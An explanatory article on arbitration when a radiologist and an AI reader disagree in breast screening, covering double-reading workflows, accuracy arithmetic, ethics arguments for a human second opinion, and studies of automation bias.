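# When a clinician and an AI system disagree on a diagnosis: arbitration by a senior clinician

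## How two readers and an arbiter reach a diagnosis

In medical imaging, arbitration is a further review in which a person makes the final decision on an examination, usually because two readers disagreed about it. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe rely on it because two people interpret each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and sometimes disagree. A machine-learning system can now do the work of one of those two people. If a radiologist finds nothing suspicious on a woman's mammogram but the AI system flags it, someone has to decide whether she comes back for more tests.

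The readers of a screening mammogram decide only whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests. Clinicians diagnose cancer later, at an assessment clinic, from more imaging and, if something still looks wrong, a biopsy.

### Double reading step by step

The NHS Breast Screening Programme's 2024 guidance on image reading requires two readers for every mammogram in England. A single reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

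A first reader examines the images, alongside the woman's earlier mammograms if the service holds them, and records an opinion on whether to recall her or return her to routine screening. A second reader examines the same images and also records an opinion. If both clear her, she returns to routine screening, which in England means another mammogram in three years. If both recall her, she normally goes to the assessment clinic. If they disagree, the discordant case goes to arbitration, where one or more experienced readers choose between the same two outcomes. She should have her result within two weeks of her appointment.

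Services can also arbitrate cases on which the readers agreed. The English programme allows this for agreed recalls, as a way to lower a high recall rate, and for women who mentioned a symptom at their appointment. Norway goes further, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). Two radiologists there score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the examination to a consensus meeting. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a meeting, and the programme recalled 3.2% of the women. At a Dublin centre that reviewed only disagreements, 1.3% of 187,333 screenings went to review, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* The share of all examinations that go to arbitration (the arbitration rate) thus depends on the local rule as well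 as on how often readers disagree.

A second opinion adds less if the second reader already knows the first reader's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, looked for this effect in the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the reporting software hid the first reader's opinion from the second. Where the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time when the opinion was hidden and 33.0% of the time when it was visible. Agreed recalls usually bypass arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with the first removes a check. The data are observational, though, and the centres may have differed in other ways. One possible sign of this is that first readers recalled slightly fewer women where the software hid their opinion, even though hiding it could not have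 changed what they saw.

### Who arbitrates

In the simplest form of arbitration, a third reader looks at the images and decides alone. Sometimes two people arbitrate together. NEJM Clinician describes a British trial of computer-aided detection, with 28,204 women, in which discordant cases went either to a third reader or to a pair of readers. A panel is a small group, and the English guidance recommends that an experienced reader lead it if newer colleagues take part. In a consensus discussion, the readers settle flagged cases together, and those who made the original readings may take part. Three to five radiologists attended the Dublin meetings, and occasionally some of them had already read the mammogram. Panels and consensus discussions overlap in practice, and English guidance uses the term "consensus panel arbitration". The format probably matters less than whether the people deciding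 have an earlier reading to defend.

Groups seem to be more common than a single third reader in England. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 33 used a group of two or more readers and 13 used a third reader. In a single-centre review, the Dublin meetings referred 40% of their discordant cases for further tests. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, counted 815 discordant cases over two years at one unit in Northern Ireland. The meetings there recalled 312 women (38%), 40 of whom had cancer.

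A "senior" clinician here is an experienced reader working at consultant level, who need not be a doctor. According to the Society of Radiographers, only qualified clinicians could arbitrate in the English breast screening programme until 2016. That year Public Health England, which then ran the programme, allowed radiographers with the right skills and experience to arbitrate alone or lead a panel. Radiographers take the images, and some train further to interpret them. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) lists more flexible staffing and fewer bottlenecks as the advantages of the change.

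Under the 2024 rules, two advanced radiographic practitioners may double read a mammogram, but a lone arbiter must be at consultant level. Arbiters should read at least 5,000 cases a year and ideally have two years' experience in breast screening. They should also work in the assessment clinic, where they find out which suspicious images turned out to be cancer. The local director of breast screening approves each arbiter and reviews their results every year. Most of these criteria come from Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016). They are sensible enough, but they rest on expert opinion rather than evidence that arbiters who meet them make better decisions.

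### Four pairs of verdicts

Hovda and colleagues consider replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI system because radiologists are in short supply. Every examination would then end in one of four pairs of verdicts.

| Radiologist | AI system | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clears | Clears | Agreement: routine screening |
| Recalls | Flags | Agreement: recall, or arbitration where the local rule requires it |
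| Clears | Flags | Disagreement: an AI-only flag |
| Recalls | Clears | Disagreement: a flag from the radiologist only |

The mammogram described at the start is an AI-only flag. If the woman has cancer and the final decision is to clear her, the tumour goes untreated until it is found, either before her next screen (an interval cancer) or at that screen (a next-round cancer). The delay matters because small tumours are easier to treat. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* links invasive cancers under 15 mm to a better prognosis. If she has no cancer and the final decision is to recall her, she faces worry, more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, although a radiologist had already judged her mammogram normal.

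When the radiologist recalls a woman and the AI system clears her, an arbiter who wrongly follows the AI system dismisses a cancer that the radiologist had spotted. If the arbiter wrongly follows the radiologist instead, a healthy woman goes through unnecessary tests.

Human arbitration sometimes clears women who turn out to have cancer. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed up 487,118 Norwegian screening examinations. Of the 911 women who later had an interval cancer, 117 had gone to consensus and been cleared. These were not necessarily all errors, since a cancer can develop after the screen or in a different place from the one that drew attention. Of the 3,024 cancers detected at screening, the same procedure found 697 after discordant readings, in which one of the two radiologists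 had judged the examination normal.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, show how often each of the four pairs of verdicts occurs when both readers are people. They used data on 401,682 English women whose readers reported working blind to each other's opinions. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and on 97.2% of later ones, where earlier images help. Across both groups, they disagreed about 14,262 women, of whom 680 (4.8%) had a cancer that was found at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. Among women whom both readers recalled, the share was 25.7%. An arbiter of discordant cases therefore sees mostly women without cancer and has to pick out the roughly one in twenty who has it. Both readers cleared another 2,925 women with cancer, so an arbiter who reviews only disagreements would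 not have seen them. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measures all come from one table. The counts below are invented, though not far from English rates.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, here 9,580 of 9,900, or about 96.8%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 80 of 400, or 20%. The cancer detection rate is 8 per 1,000 women screened.

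A drop of one percentage point in specificity would add 99 healthy women to the 400 recalls, an increase of about a quarter.

Sensitivity is the hardest of these to measure because the 20 missed cancers are discovered only in the years after the screen. A study without long follow-up can report recalls and detected cancers but not true sensitivity. The result also depends on which later cancers the researchers count as missed. Cooper and colleagues counted interval cancers within three years, while Quinn and colleagues also included cancers found at the next screen.

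The NHS Breast Screening Programme tells its services that an arbiter can raise specificity but not sensitivity. Arbiters see only women whom someone has already flagged or who reported a symptom, so in ordinary discordant cases they can at best keep every cancer already flagged, and each cancer they wrongly clear lowers sensitivity. Two readers and an arbiter can still find more cancers than one reader working alone, because the second reader flags women whom the first did not.

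An AI system gives each examination a score and flags it as suspicious if the score is above a threshold called the operating point, which users can typically choose. If the table described an AI system on its own, the system would flag 400 women and catch 80 cancers. If the hospital then lowered the operating point so that the system flagged 700 women and caught 88 cancers, sensitivity would rise to 88%, specificity would fall to about 93.8% and PPV would fall to 12.6%. Arbiters would also have more cases to review, because every extra flag on a woman whom the radiologist clears creates another discordant case.

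Human readers also differ in how readily they recall women, though this can't be adjusted as directly as an AI threshold. Quinn and colleagues grouped readers by recall rate and found that two readers with high recall rates agreed least, apparently because each recalled different extra women. They argue that anyone choosing an AI threshold should consider how much the human readers vary. Hovda and colleagues add that the right threshold may depend on local cancer incidence, the mammography equipment and the screening protocol. An accuracy figure for an AI system therefore applies to one threshold, and a different threshold could change both the accuracy and the number of disagreements.

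### What two people and an arbiter achieve

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) gives a baseline for screening in which people do all the reading. It used one year of routine records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader recalled 38,295 of them (4.76%). If a recall from either reader had been enough, 49,857 women (6.19%) would have come back for tests. Arbitration reduced the number to 32,863 (4.08%), which is lower than the first reader's rate. These results pool centres with different procedures. *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* (Yee) reports that 11 of the centres used a third reader and 22 used a consensus process, and that only 12 hid the first opinion from the second reader.

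The centres detected 7,055 cancers, of which 627 (8.89%) were flagged only by the second reader. The first reader passed these women as normal, the second did not, and arbitration upheld the recall, so the figure measures the second reader's contribution, not the number of cancers that arbitration saved or lost. The 7,055 total covers only cancers detected through screening, so it excludes any that arbitration wrongly dismissed. The study therefore shows that arbitration removed about a third of the recalls that either reader had wanted, but not how many cancers were missed as a result.

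The value of finding the extra 627 cancers is also somewhat uncertain. They were more often ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts (30.5%, against 22.0% of the other cancers). The invasive ones were smaller on average (14.2 mm, against 16.7 mm). Finding such cancers early may help the women, but some of these cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. According to Yee, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cautioned that a reader working alone might not perform like a first reader in a team, which makes 4.76% an imperfect guide to what single reading would produce.

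In these centres, a disagreement always went to a third person or a group. When one of the two readers is an AI system, a programme can keep that arrangement, with a senior clinician making the final decision. It can instead leave the decision to the radiologist who read the mammogram, who may treat the AI system's output as advice. Or it can use the AI system's score to determine which examinations the system decides and which people decide.

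## The case for sending disagreements to a senior clinician

A programme can replace the second reader with an AI system and leave the rest of double reading unchanged, including arbitration by a senior clinician. The reasons for keeping the arbiter are both statistical and ethical: a mistake is likely when the doctor and the AI system disagree, and a doctor who overrules the system or defers to it should be able to explain why.

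### The AI system as second reader

In this design, the AI system scores the images without using the first reader's opinion. If the two disagree, the arbiter sees both verdicts. In an additional read, by contrast, people keep all their usual work, and the AI system can only send back cases they have cleared.

The design appeals to programmes short of staff because nobody has to reread an ordinary mammogram to confirm that it is normal. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. Some women would still need two human readers, because the AI tool tested in that study could not handle 8.7% of the selected examinations, for reasons such as breast implants or a non-standard number of images.

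An early test of the idea was a simulation by McKinney and colleagues at Google Health, published in January 2020. They had built a model to find cancer on mammograms and evaluated it on scans from almost 26,000 women at three NHS hospital groups, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020). In a small secondary analysis, they compared the model's decision with the first reader's and sent the scan to a second reader only if the two differed. This reduced the second reader's workload by up to 88%.

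The second reader does half of the reading, so removing 88% of second reads removes about 44% of all reads. Roughly one scan in eight still needed a second person to read it.

A simulation like this combines decisions from old records with the output of a new model, so it can't show how an arbiter would respond to a finding that only the AI flagged. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, retrospective simulations may also underestimate how much arbitration is needed. Etta Pisano, a radiologist who wrote a commentary on the Google study, expected that findings the reading radiologist had not seen would require extra investigation, which might increase recalls.

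Later studies addressed some of these gaps. Most of the British images in the Google study came from machines made by Hologic. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* covered 275,900 mammograms and equipment from four manufacturers. It found a workload reduction of 30% to 44.8%, with accuracy at least non-inferior to that of two human readers, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance. This study was retrospective too. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate the cases afresh and found that sensitivity and specificity were again non-inferior, though more cases went to arbitration.

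### When an arbiter improves accuracy

A simple model shows what the arbiter has to contribute. Suppose every examination has one right answer, either to recall the patient or to clear them. The first reader gives the right answer with probability h, the AI system with probability a, and the arbiter, when the two disagree, with probability q. Suppose the errors of the first reader and the AI system are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

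| First reader | AI system | Share of cases | If h = a = 0.8 | Chance that the final decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | ha | 0.64 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | h(1 − a) | 0.16 | q |
| Wrong | Right | a(1 − h) | 0.16 | q |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − h)(1 − a) | 0.04 | 0 |

Multiplying each share by the last column and adding up gives the accuracy of the whole process:

accuracy = ha + [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]q

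The part in square brackets is the share of cases on which the first reader and the AI system disagree, which is 0.32 in the example. An arbiter who is right in 90% of these cases raises accuracy to 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.928. An arbiter who is right in only half of them, as a coin toss would be, leaves accuracy at 0.80, the same as the first reader alone. A perfect arbiter would reach 0.96, because the 4% of cases on which both are wrong are not sent to arbitration.

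The break-even point follows from the same table. A first reader working alone is right in ha + h(1 − a) of cases. Arbitration does better than this only if

q > h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

The right-hand side is the share of disagreements in which the first reader was right, so the arbiter has to be right more often in these cases than the first reader was. Similarly, arbitration does better than the AI system alone only if q is greater than the share of disagreements in which the AI system was right. The two shares add up to 1, so an arbiter has to be right in more than half of the disagreements to improve on both.

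The arbiter has to be more accurate if one side is stronger than the other. Suppose the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the AI system in 90%. The AI system is then right in about 69% of disagreements. An arbiter who is right in 60% of them brings overall accuracy to 87.6%, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI system alone. The statistical reason for wanting a senior arbiter is that an average colleague might not be accurate enough to improve on the stronger side.

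For a programme that already uses two people and an arbiter, the relevant comparison is between the AI system and the person it replaces. If the two are equally accurate, the formula gives the same result for both, and the programme saves one of its two human reads without losing accuracy. A more accurate AI system helps a little. With h at 0.8 and q at 0.9, increasing a from 0.8 to 0.9 raises overall accuracy from 0.928 to 0.954.

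### Shared errors and hard cases

The independence assumption makes these results look better than they would be in practice. Some cancers are faint or hidden by dense tissue, and a person and an AI system may both miss them. Suppose each is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong in 12% of cases instead of 4%. They now disagree on only 16% of cases, and an arbiter who is right in 90% of these raises accuracy to 0.864 instead of 0.928, which halves the gain over a single reader. If the two always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and arbitration would not improve accuracy.

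Hard cases also lower q. Easy mammograms rarely cause disagreement, so an arbiter who is right on 90% of routine cases will probably be right less often on the cases that reach arbitration. If q is 0.65 in the example with shared errors, overall accuracy is 0.824, only 2.4 percentage points higher than the first reader's alone.

The break-even rule still holds when errors overlap, because it depends only on who was right in the disagreements. The gain over the first reader is the share of cases in disagreement multiplied by the difference between q and the break-even value. In the last example, the gain is 0.16 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.024.

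All this applies to two human readers as well, but an AI system may share fewer errors with a radiologist than another radiologist does, which is probably the best argument for using AI as the second reader. AuntMinnie reproduces two pairs of images from the Google study. In one pair, the AI system found a small, irregular mass that all six radiologists in an American comparison had missed. In the other, all six radiologists found a dense mass that the AI system had missed. The images were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the errors differ.

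Seniority also seems to affect how far one human reader follows another. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that readers in a British service agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced and less often when the second was. It found no harm to the service's results. An AI system that isn't shown the first reader's opinion can't be influenced by that reader's seniority, although it can still fail on the same difficult images as the reader.

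### Why neither side should win automatically

Arbitration would waste time if the same side were nearly always right, because a programme could adopt a fixed rule such as "follow the AI system" or "follow the radiologist". *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the data needed to judge such rules.

The study took place at the National University Hospital in Singapore, where 17 radiologists read screening and diagnostic mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Four were consultants, four senior residents and nine junior residents (residents are doctors still training in the specialty). Each radiologist read all the mammograms without AI assistance and then, after a month's break, read them again with a risk score and a heatmap from a commercial system called FxMammo. The system's overall performance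 did not differ significantly from the consultants'.

Goh and colleagues also counted who was right when a radiologist and the AI system disagreed. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Radiologists | Disagreements | AI system right | AI system right, women with cancer | AI system right, women without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 54.5% | 157 of 223 (70.4%) | 17 of 96 (17.7%) |
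| Senior residents | 380 | 62.6% | 215 of 275 (78.2%) | 23 of 105 (21.9%) |
| Junior residents | 838 | 66.8% | 502 of 599 (83.8%) | 58 of 239 (24.3%) |

As expected, the AI system did better against less experienced radiologists. Against consultants, it was right only slightly more than half the time. The last two columns matter more. When the AI system and a radiologist disagreed, the AI system was usually right if the woman had cancer and usually wrong if she did not, because it flagged women more readily than the radiologists did. The overall figure of 54.5% averages these two very different results, and it depends on half of the women having cancer.

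In screening, the share of women with cancer is closer to 1%. If the consultants' results applied to 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer, the consultant and the AI system would disagree about roughly 22 women with cancer and 950 without it. The consultant would be right in about 81% of these disagreements, but always following the consultant would mean dismissing about 16 of the 22 disputed cancers. Always following the AI system would catch those 16 but recall about 780 healthy women whom the consultant had cleared. A good arbiter could do better than either rule by upholding the AI system's correct flags and dismissing most of the others.

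Consultants were right in 29.6% of disagreements about women with cancer and in 82.3% of those about women without it. Under the break-even rule, an arbiter would have to exceed both figures to improve on a consultant in both groups. Treating every AI-only flag the same way would not achieve this, because upholding them all would fail among the women without cancer and dismissing them all would fail among the women with it.

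These numbers are only a rough guide to screening. The study set its threshold by the Youden index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, and a screening programme would probably choose a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. The study also included few consultants, and their 319 disagreements with the AI system concerned only 145 women, because several consultants could disagree with it about the same mammogram.

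Using the study to judge an independent second reader raises a further problem. The counts of disagreements fit the published sensitivities and specificities only if they come from the session with AI assistance, so the radiologists had already seen the AI system's output and decided against it. A first reader who worked without that output would probably disagree with the AI system more often, and each side might be right in a different share of the disagreements.

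### The ethical case for another human opinion

An arbiter might be worth having even if the gain in accuracy were small. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2021), Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor who disagrees with an AI system can't responsibly settle the matter alone.

The case for arbitration by a senior clinician starts with disagreements between two doctors. If both are equally qualified and have the same evidence, each has a reason to be less confident on learning that the other disagrees. The physician in charge makes the final decision and so has to justify keeping or changing the original diagnosis. The doctors usually talk it through, each explaining how they weighed the evidence, until one persuades the other or they agree that they need more tests.

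An AI system can't take part in such a conversation because it produces a diagnosis without offering reasons or responding to them. Kempt and Nagel accept that software can show which features of the input most affected a result, but they argue that the physician then has to interpret those features and may read their own assumptions into them. Changing the system's settings until the output looks sensible would defeat the purpose of having a check. The physician is therefore unable to justify either relying on a conclusion that nobody has explained or dismissing evidence without knowing what is wrong with it.

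Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" as their solution. If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge, the physician must get a second opinion from another physician. If the system agrees, its output counts as confirming evidence and no one else needs to be involved. One of their examples is the mandatory second reading in German breast screening.

One objection is that the AI system might be more accurate, in which case a doctor who followed it and turned out to be wrong would arguably be less to blame. Kempt and Nagel reply that a good track record is a reason to trust the system in general, but does not explain its diagnosis of a particular patient. They add that if doctors could defer to the system without making their own diagnosis, nobody would be responsible for its mistakes. Another objection, which they attribute to Braun and colleagues, is that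 doctors routinely weigh uncertain evidence and can treat the AI system's output as more evidence. Kempt and Nagel answer that this abandons the idea of a second opinion, which is supposed to be a full diagnosis of equal standing. This answer seems weaker, because a radiologist might be content to lose the label "second opinion" if the extra evidence were useful.

The argument also does not show that the other physician must be senior, since any qualified colleague can exchange reasons. The case for seniority comes from the need for a high q. Some forms of arbitration also satisfy the argument better than others. In a consensus discussion, the first reader can explain what they saw and hear why a colleague disagrees, whereas a third reader who decides without speaking to the first adds another qualified judgement but no exchange of reasons.

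Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that the rule gives up some of the time AI could save and assumes that another physician is available. Where there are no doctors, they think the need for care outweighs concerns about responsibility. In a companion piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they warn that a physician might look at the AI system's diagnosis first and then fit their own to it. A system that gives its output only in response to the physician's diagnosis would help prevent this. Double reading can provide the same protection by withholding the AI result until the first reader has recorded an opinion.

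Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, agree that a second physician brings in more expertise and can help make the final decision answerable to the patient, but they doubt that consulting one is always the right response. In their hypothetical example, an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with a blood clot in the lung, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Waiting for another opinion could be dangerous, and the second physician might add to the disagreement by suggesting a third option.

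Neither problem is as serious in breast screening. The arbiter's decision will always match one of the two existing verdicts, and a screening result is less urgent, so a short delay for arbitration is unlikely to cause harm. They also point out that a conversation between two physicians may settle what the physicians think but does not reveal why the AI system reached a different conclusion, and this does apply to screening.

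### Whether agreement also needs scrutiny

The rule of disagreement treats a matching diagnosis as reassurance. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, think this is a mistake. Two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and you can only find out by asking them to explain their reasoning. An AI system can't explain why it agrees or disagrees. A physician who treats its output as confirmation should therefore have to justify doing so.

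Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreement with an AI system calls for another physician, agreement should too, so every case would need a further human opinion. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without the AI system, which they regard as a possible reason to reject the rule altogether. They suggest other responses, including AI systems that are easier to interpret and training doctors to check that a system remains accurate. They also concede that opacity may matter less in relatively simple visual tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer from its appearance.

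Pozzi and colleagues describe a real danger, which they call "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues. It occurs when the clinician and the AI system agree on a wrong diagnosis, which makes the clinician more confident in it. In the model with h = a = 0.8, agreed verdicts are right 94% of the time if errors are independent, but only 86% of the time with the shared errors described above. Agreement is still informative, since a single reader would be right 80% of the time, but less so when the first reader and the AI system tend to fail on the same cases.

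Discordant cases deserve more scrutiny than agreed ones. When both readers are people, as in Quinn and colleagues' data, cancer is several times more common among women on whom they disagree than among those whom both clear. An arbiter is therefore much more likely to catch a cancer by reviewing discordant cases. The proportions could be different with an AI system as the second reader, but reviewing every case that both readers clear would still restore the second human read that the design was meant to avoid.

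Agreed recalls are few enough for a programme to review them all, and one of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied already does so. For agreed clearances, it is more realistic to monitor the AI system's accuracy over time, as Jongsma and Sand propose, and to include interval cancers in women whom both readers cleared.

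## The case for leaving the decision with the clinician who reads first

In the adviser design, the AI system gives its output to the clinician reading the examination. The clinician can change their mind, look again at part of the image or ignore the output, and then signs the report. If they disagree with the AI system, they settle the disagreement themselves, and nobody else reviews the case.

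Some hospitals already leave the decision with the clinician who reads first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a system that checks chest CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. If the system detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. A radiologist signs the report in both cases.

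The hospital also has to choose when the clinician sees the output. In concurrent reading, the output is on the screen from the start. In sequential reading, the clinician records an opinion before seeing the output and can then revise that opinion. Sequential reading takes longer but leaves a record of every disagreement, so the hospital can check how often clinicians changed their minds and whether they were right to. In concurrent reading, a radiologist might overlook a tumour that they would have noticed unaided, and nobody would know that the AI system had made a difference.

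### Why one clinician might be enough

A clinician treating the patient knows things the images don't show. With a suspected lung clot, for example, it matters whether the patient has recently had surgery or spent a long time in bed. An arbiter could find this out, but only by reading the notes or asking. The argument is weaker in breast screening, because the person reading a mammogram has usually never met the woman. It also weakens as AI systems take in more than images or recordings.

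Speed is a stronger argument in emergencies. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, more than 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated appropriately. A radiologist who can decide at once doesn't have to find a senior colleague in the middle of the night.

A clinician who decides alone also has reason to be careful, knowing that nobody else will catch a mistake. When several people handle a case, each may count on another to do so. Sole responsibility could therefore help against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Dratsch, who studied this bias in mammography, suggests in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce it.

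Finally, the design requires no work from senior clinicians, and AI advice may supply some of the expertise that a less specialised reader lacks. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI support raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast imaging specialists.

All this depends on clinicians using the advice well. In effect, each clinician arbitrates their own disagreements with the AI system, so the break-even rule for arbiters applies to them too.

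### When the AI system misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how readers respond to bad AI advice. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial system made by Lunit. The system marked any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 were cancers.

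On the 14 cancers that the AI system missed, the experienced readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

On the 14 mammograms with false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers recalled fewer healthy women with AI than without it. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may explain why. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her mammogram unaided. Only two recalled her when they also saw the AI system's three marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. A score of 35 may have reassured readers about something that already looked suspicious. If so, they were still following the AI system, although the study counted its output as a false alarm.

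The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But the difference seems too small to account for the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI system had not marked it.

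The study was a pilot with one company's software, and Hall notes that the readers had little experience with AI. They also always read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from any effect of seeing the cases a second time. Most importantly, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test set, which is presumably a much larger share than AI systems miss in normal use.

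Treating the two medians as averages allows a rough comparison of harm and benefit. If an AI system misses 20 of every 100 cancers, readers would find about 14 of those 20 unaided but only 8 with AI. To offset that loss, the system would have to help them find about six more of the 80 it detects, raising their sensitivity on those cancers by roughly 8 percentage points.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search efficient if the AI system marks the right place, but it could make a tumour elsewhere easier to miss.

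AI advice can also change how readily people recall patients in general. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a Swedish study in which three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and later with it. The study used double reading, with a consensus discussion of every flagged mammogram. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Both figures moved towards those of the AI system alone, which were 69% and 96%.

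Reading time per mammogram also fell by 38%, and a programme might accept slightly lower sensitivity in return for far fewer false alarms. But false alarms were unusually common in this study because the radiologists were reading a list with many cancers, and without AI they recalled about a third of the healthy women. Specificity in the original screening was already 98%, which leaves little room for the same improvement. The loss of cancers is also a reason for caution about arbitration, since the people in the consensus discussion could see the AI output too. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had detected without it, and detected only 16 that they had missed.

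### Too much trust and too little

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, used sequential reading, so each disagreement can be traced to the clinician's final answer. Their AI system uses recordings of a hoarse patient's voice and some information about the patient to suggest a diagnosis before a doctor examines the larynx with a camera. Thirty-two Chinese ear, nose and throat clinicians, from trainees to chief physicians, each assessed 25 people and chose one of seven categories for each person, such as a benign growth, a possible cancer or a healthy voice. One to two weeks later, they saw the same information again, along with their first answer and the AI system's assessment, and could keep or change their answer.

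Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. The table below uses counts calculated from the published results to divide the 800 assessments by who was right at the start.

| Clinician's first answer | AI system | Assessments | Clinician right after seeing the AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 296 | 281 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 94 |
| Right | Wrong | 102 | 74 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 162 | 5 |

The AI system was wrong in 264 assessments. In 28 of these, the clinician over-relied on it and changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in 5 the clinician changed a wrong answer to a right one. When the AI system was right and the clinician was wrong, the clinician kept a wrong answer 146 times out of 240. The clinicians therefore made both mistakes, but under-reliance was more common.

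Clinicians and the AI system initially disagreed in 429 assessments, and in 151 of these the clinician ended up agreeing with the AI system. In 87 of the disagreements, both were wrong. In the other 342, one of them was right, and the clinician's final answer was correct 49% of the time. That was better than the 30% clinicians would have achieved by never changing their minds, but worse than the 70% they would have achieved by always following the AI system.

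A little algebra shows why more trust or less trust can't fix this. Take the disagreements in which one side is right. Let p be the share in which that side is the AI system, r the chance that the clinician accepts correct advice and w the chance that incorrect advice leads them to give up a right answer. The share that the clinician gets right is

q = pr + (1 − p)(1 − w)

If the clinician accepts good and bad advice equally often, so that r = w, then q falls between 1 − p, the result of never accepting advice, and p, the result of always accepting it. A more trusting clinician does better if the AI system is usually right and worse if it is usually wrong, but can't do better than both always accepting and never accepting advice. To do that, the clinician has to accept correct advice more often than incorrect advice. If p is 0.7, for instance, a clinician who accepts 90% of correct advice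 can accept up to about three-quarters of incorrect advice and still do better than the AI system.

The clinicians in this study were not very good at telling when the AI system was right. They adopted its answer in 39% of disagreements when it was right and in 30% when it was wrong, and Hou and colleagues do not regard this as robust evidence that the clinicians were selective. The system showed how consistent its assessments of a patient were, but this didn't noticeably affect how much the clinicians improved.

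Seniority might affect which mistake is more common. Trainees ended up matching the AI system in 67.4% of their disagreements with it, and chief physicians in 9.2%. The trainees' accuracy improved by 13.3 percentage points and the chief physicians' by 3.3. Each group had only six people, and some of the other analyses showed no clear difference, so these figures could easily change in a larger study. Still, they suggest that a senior clinician who resists bad advice may also resist good advice.

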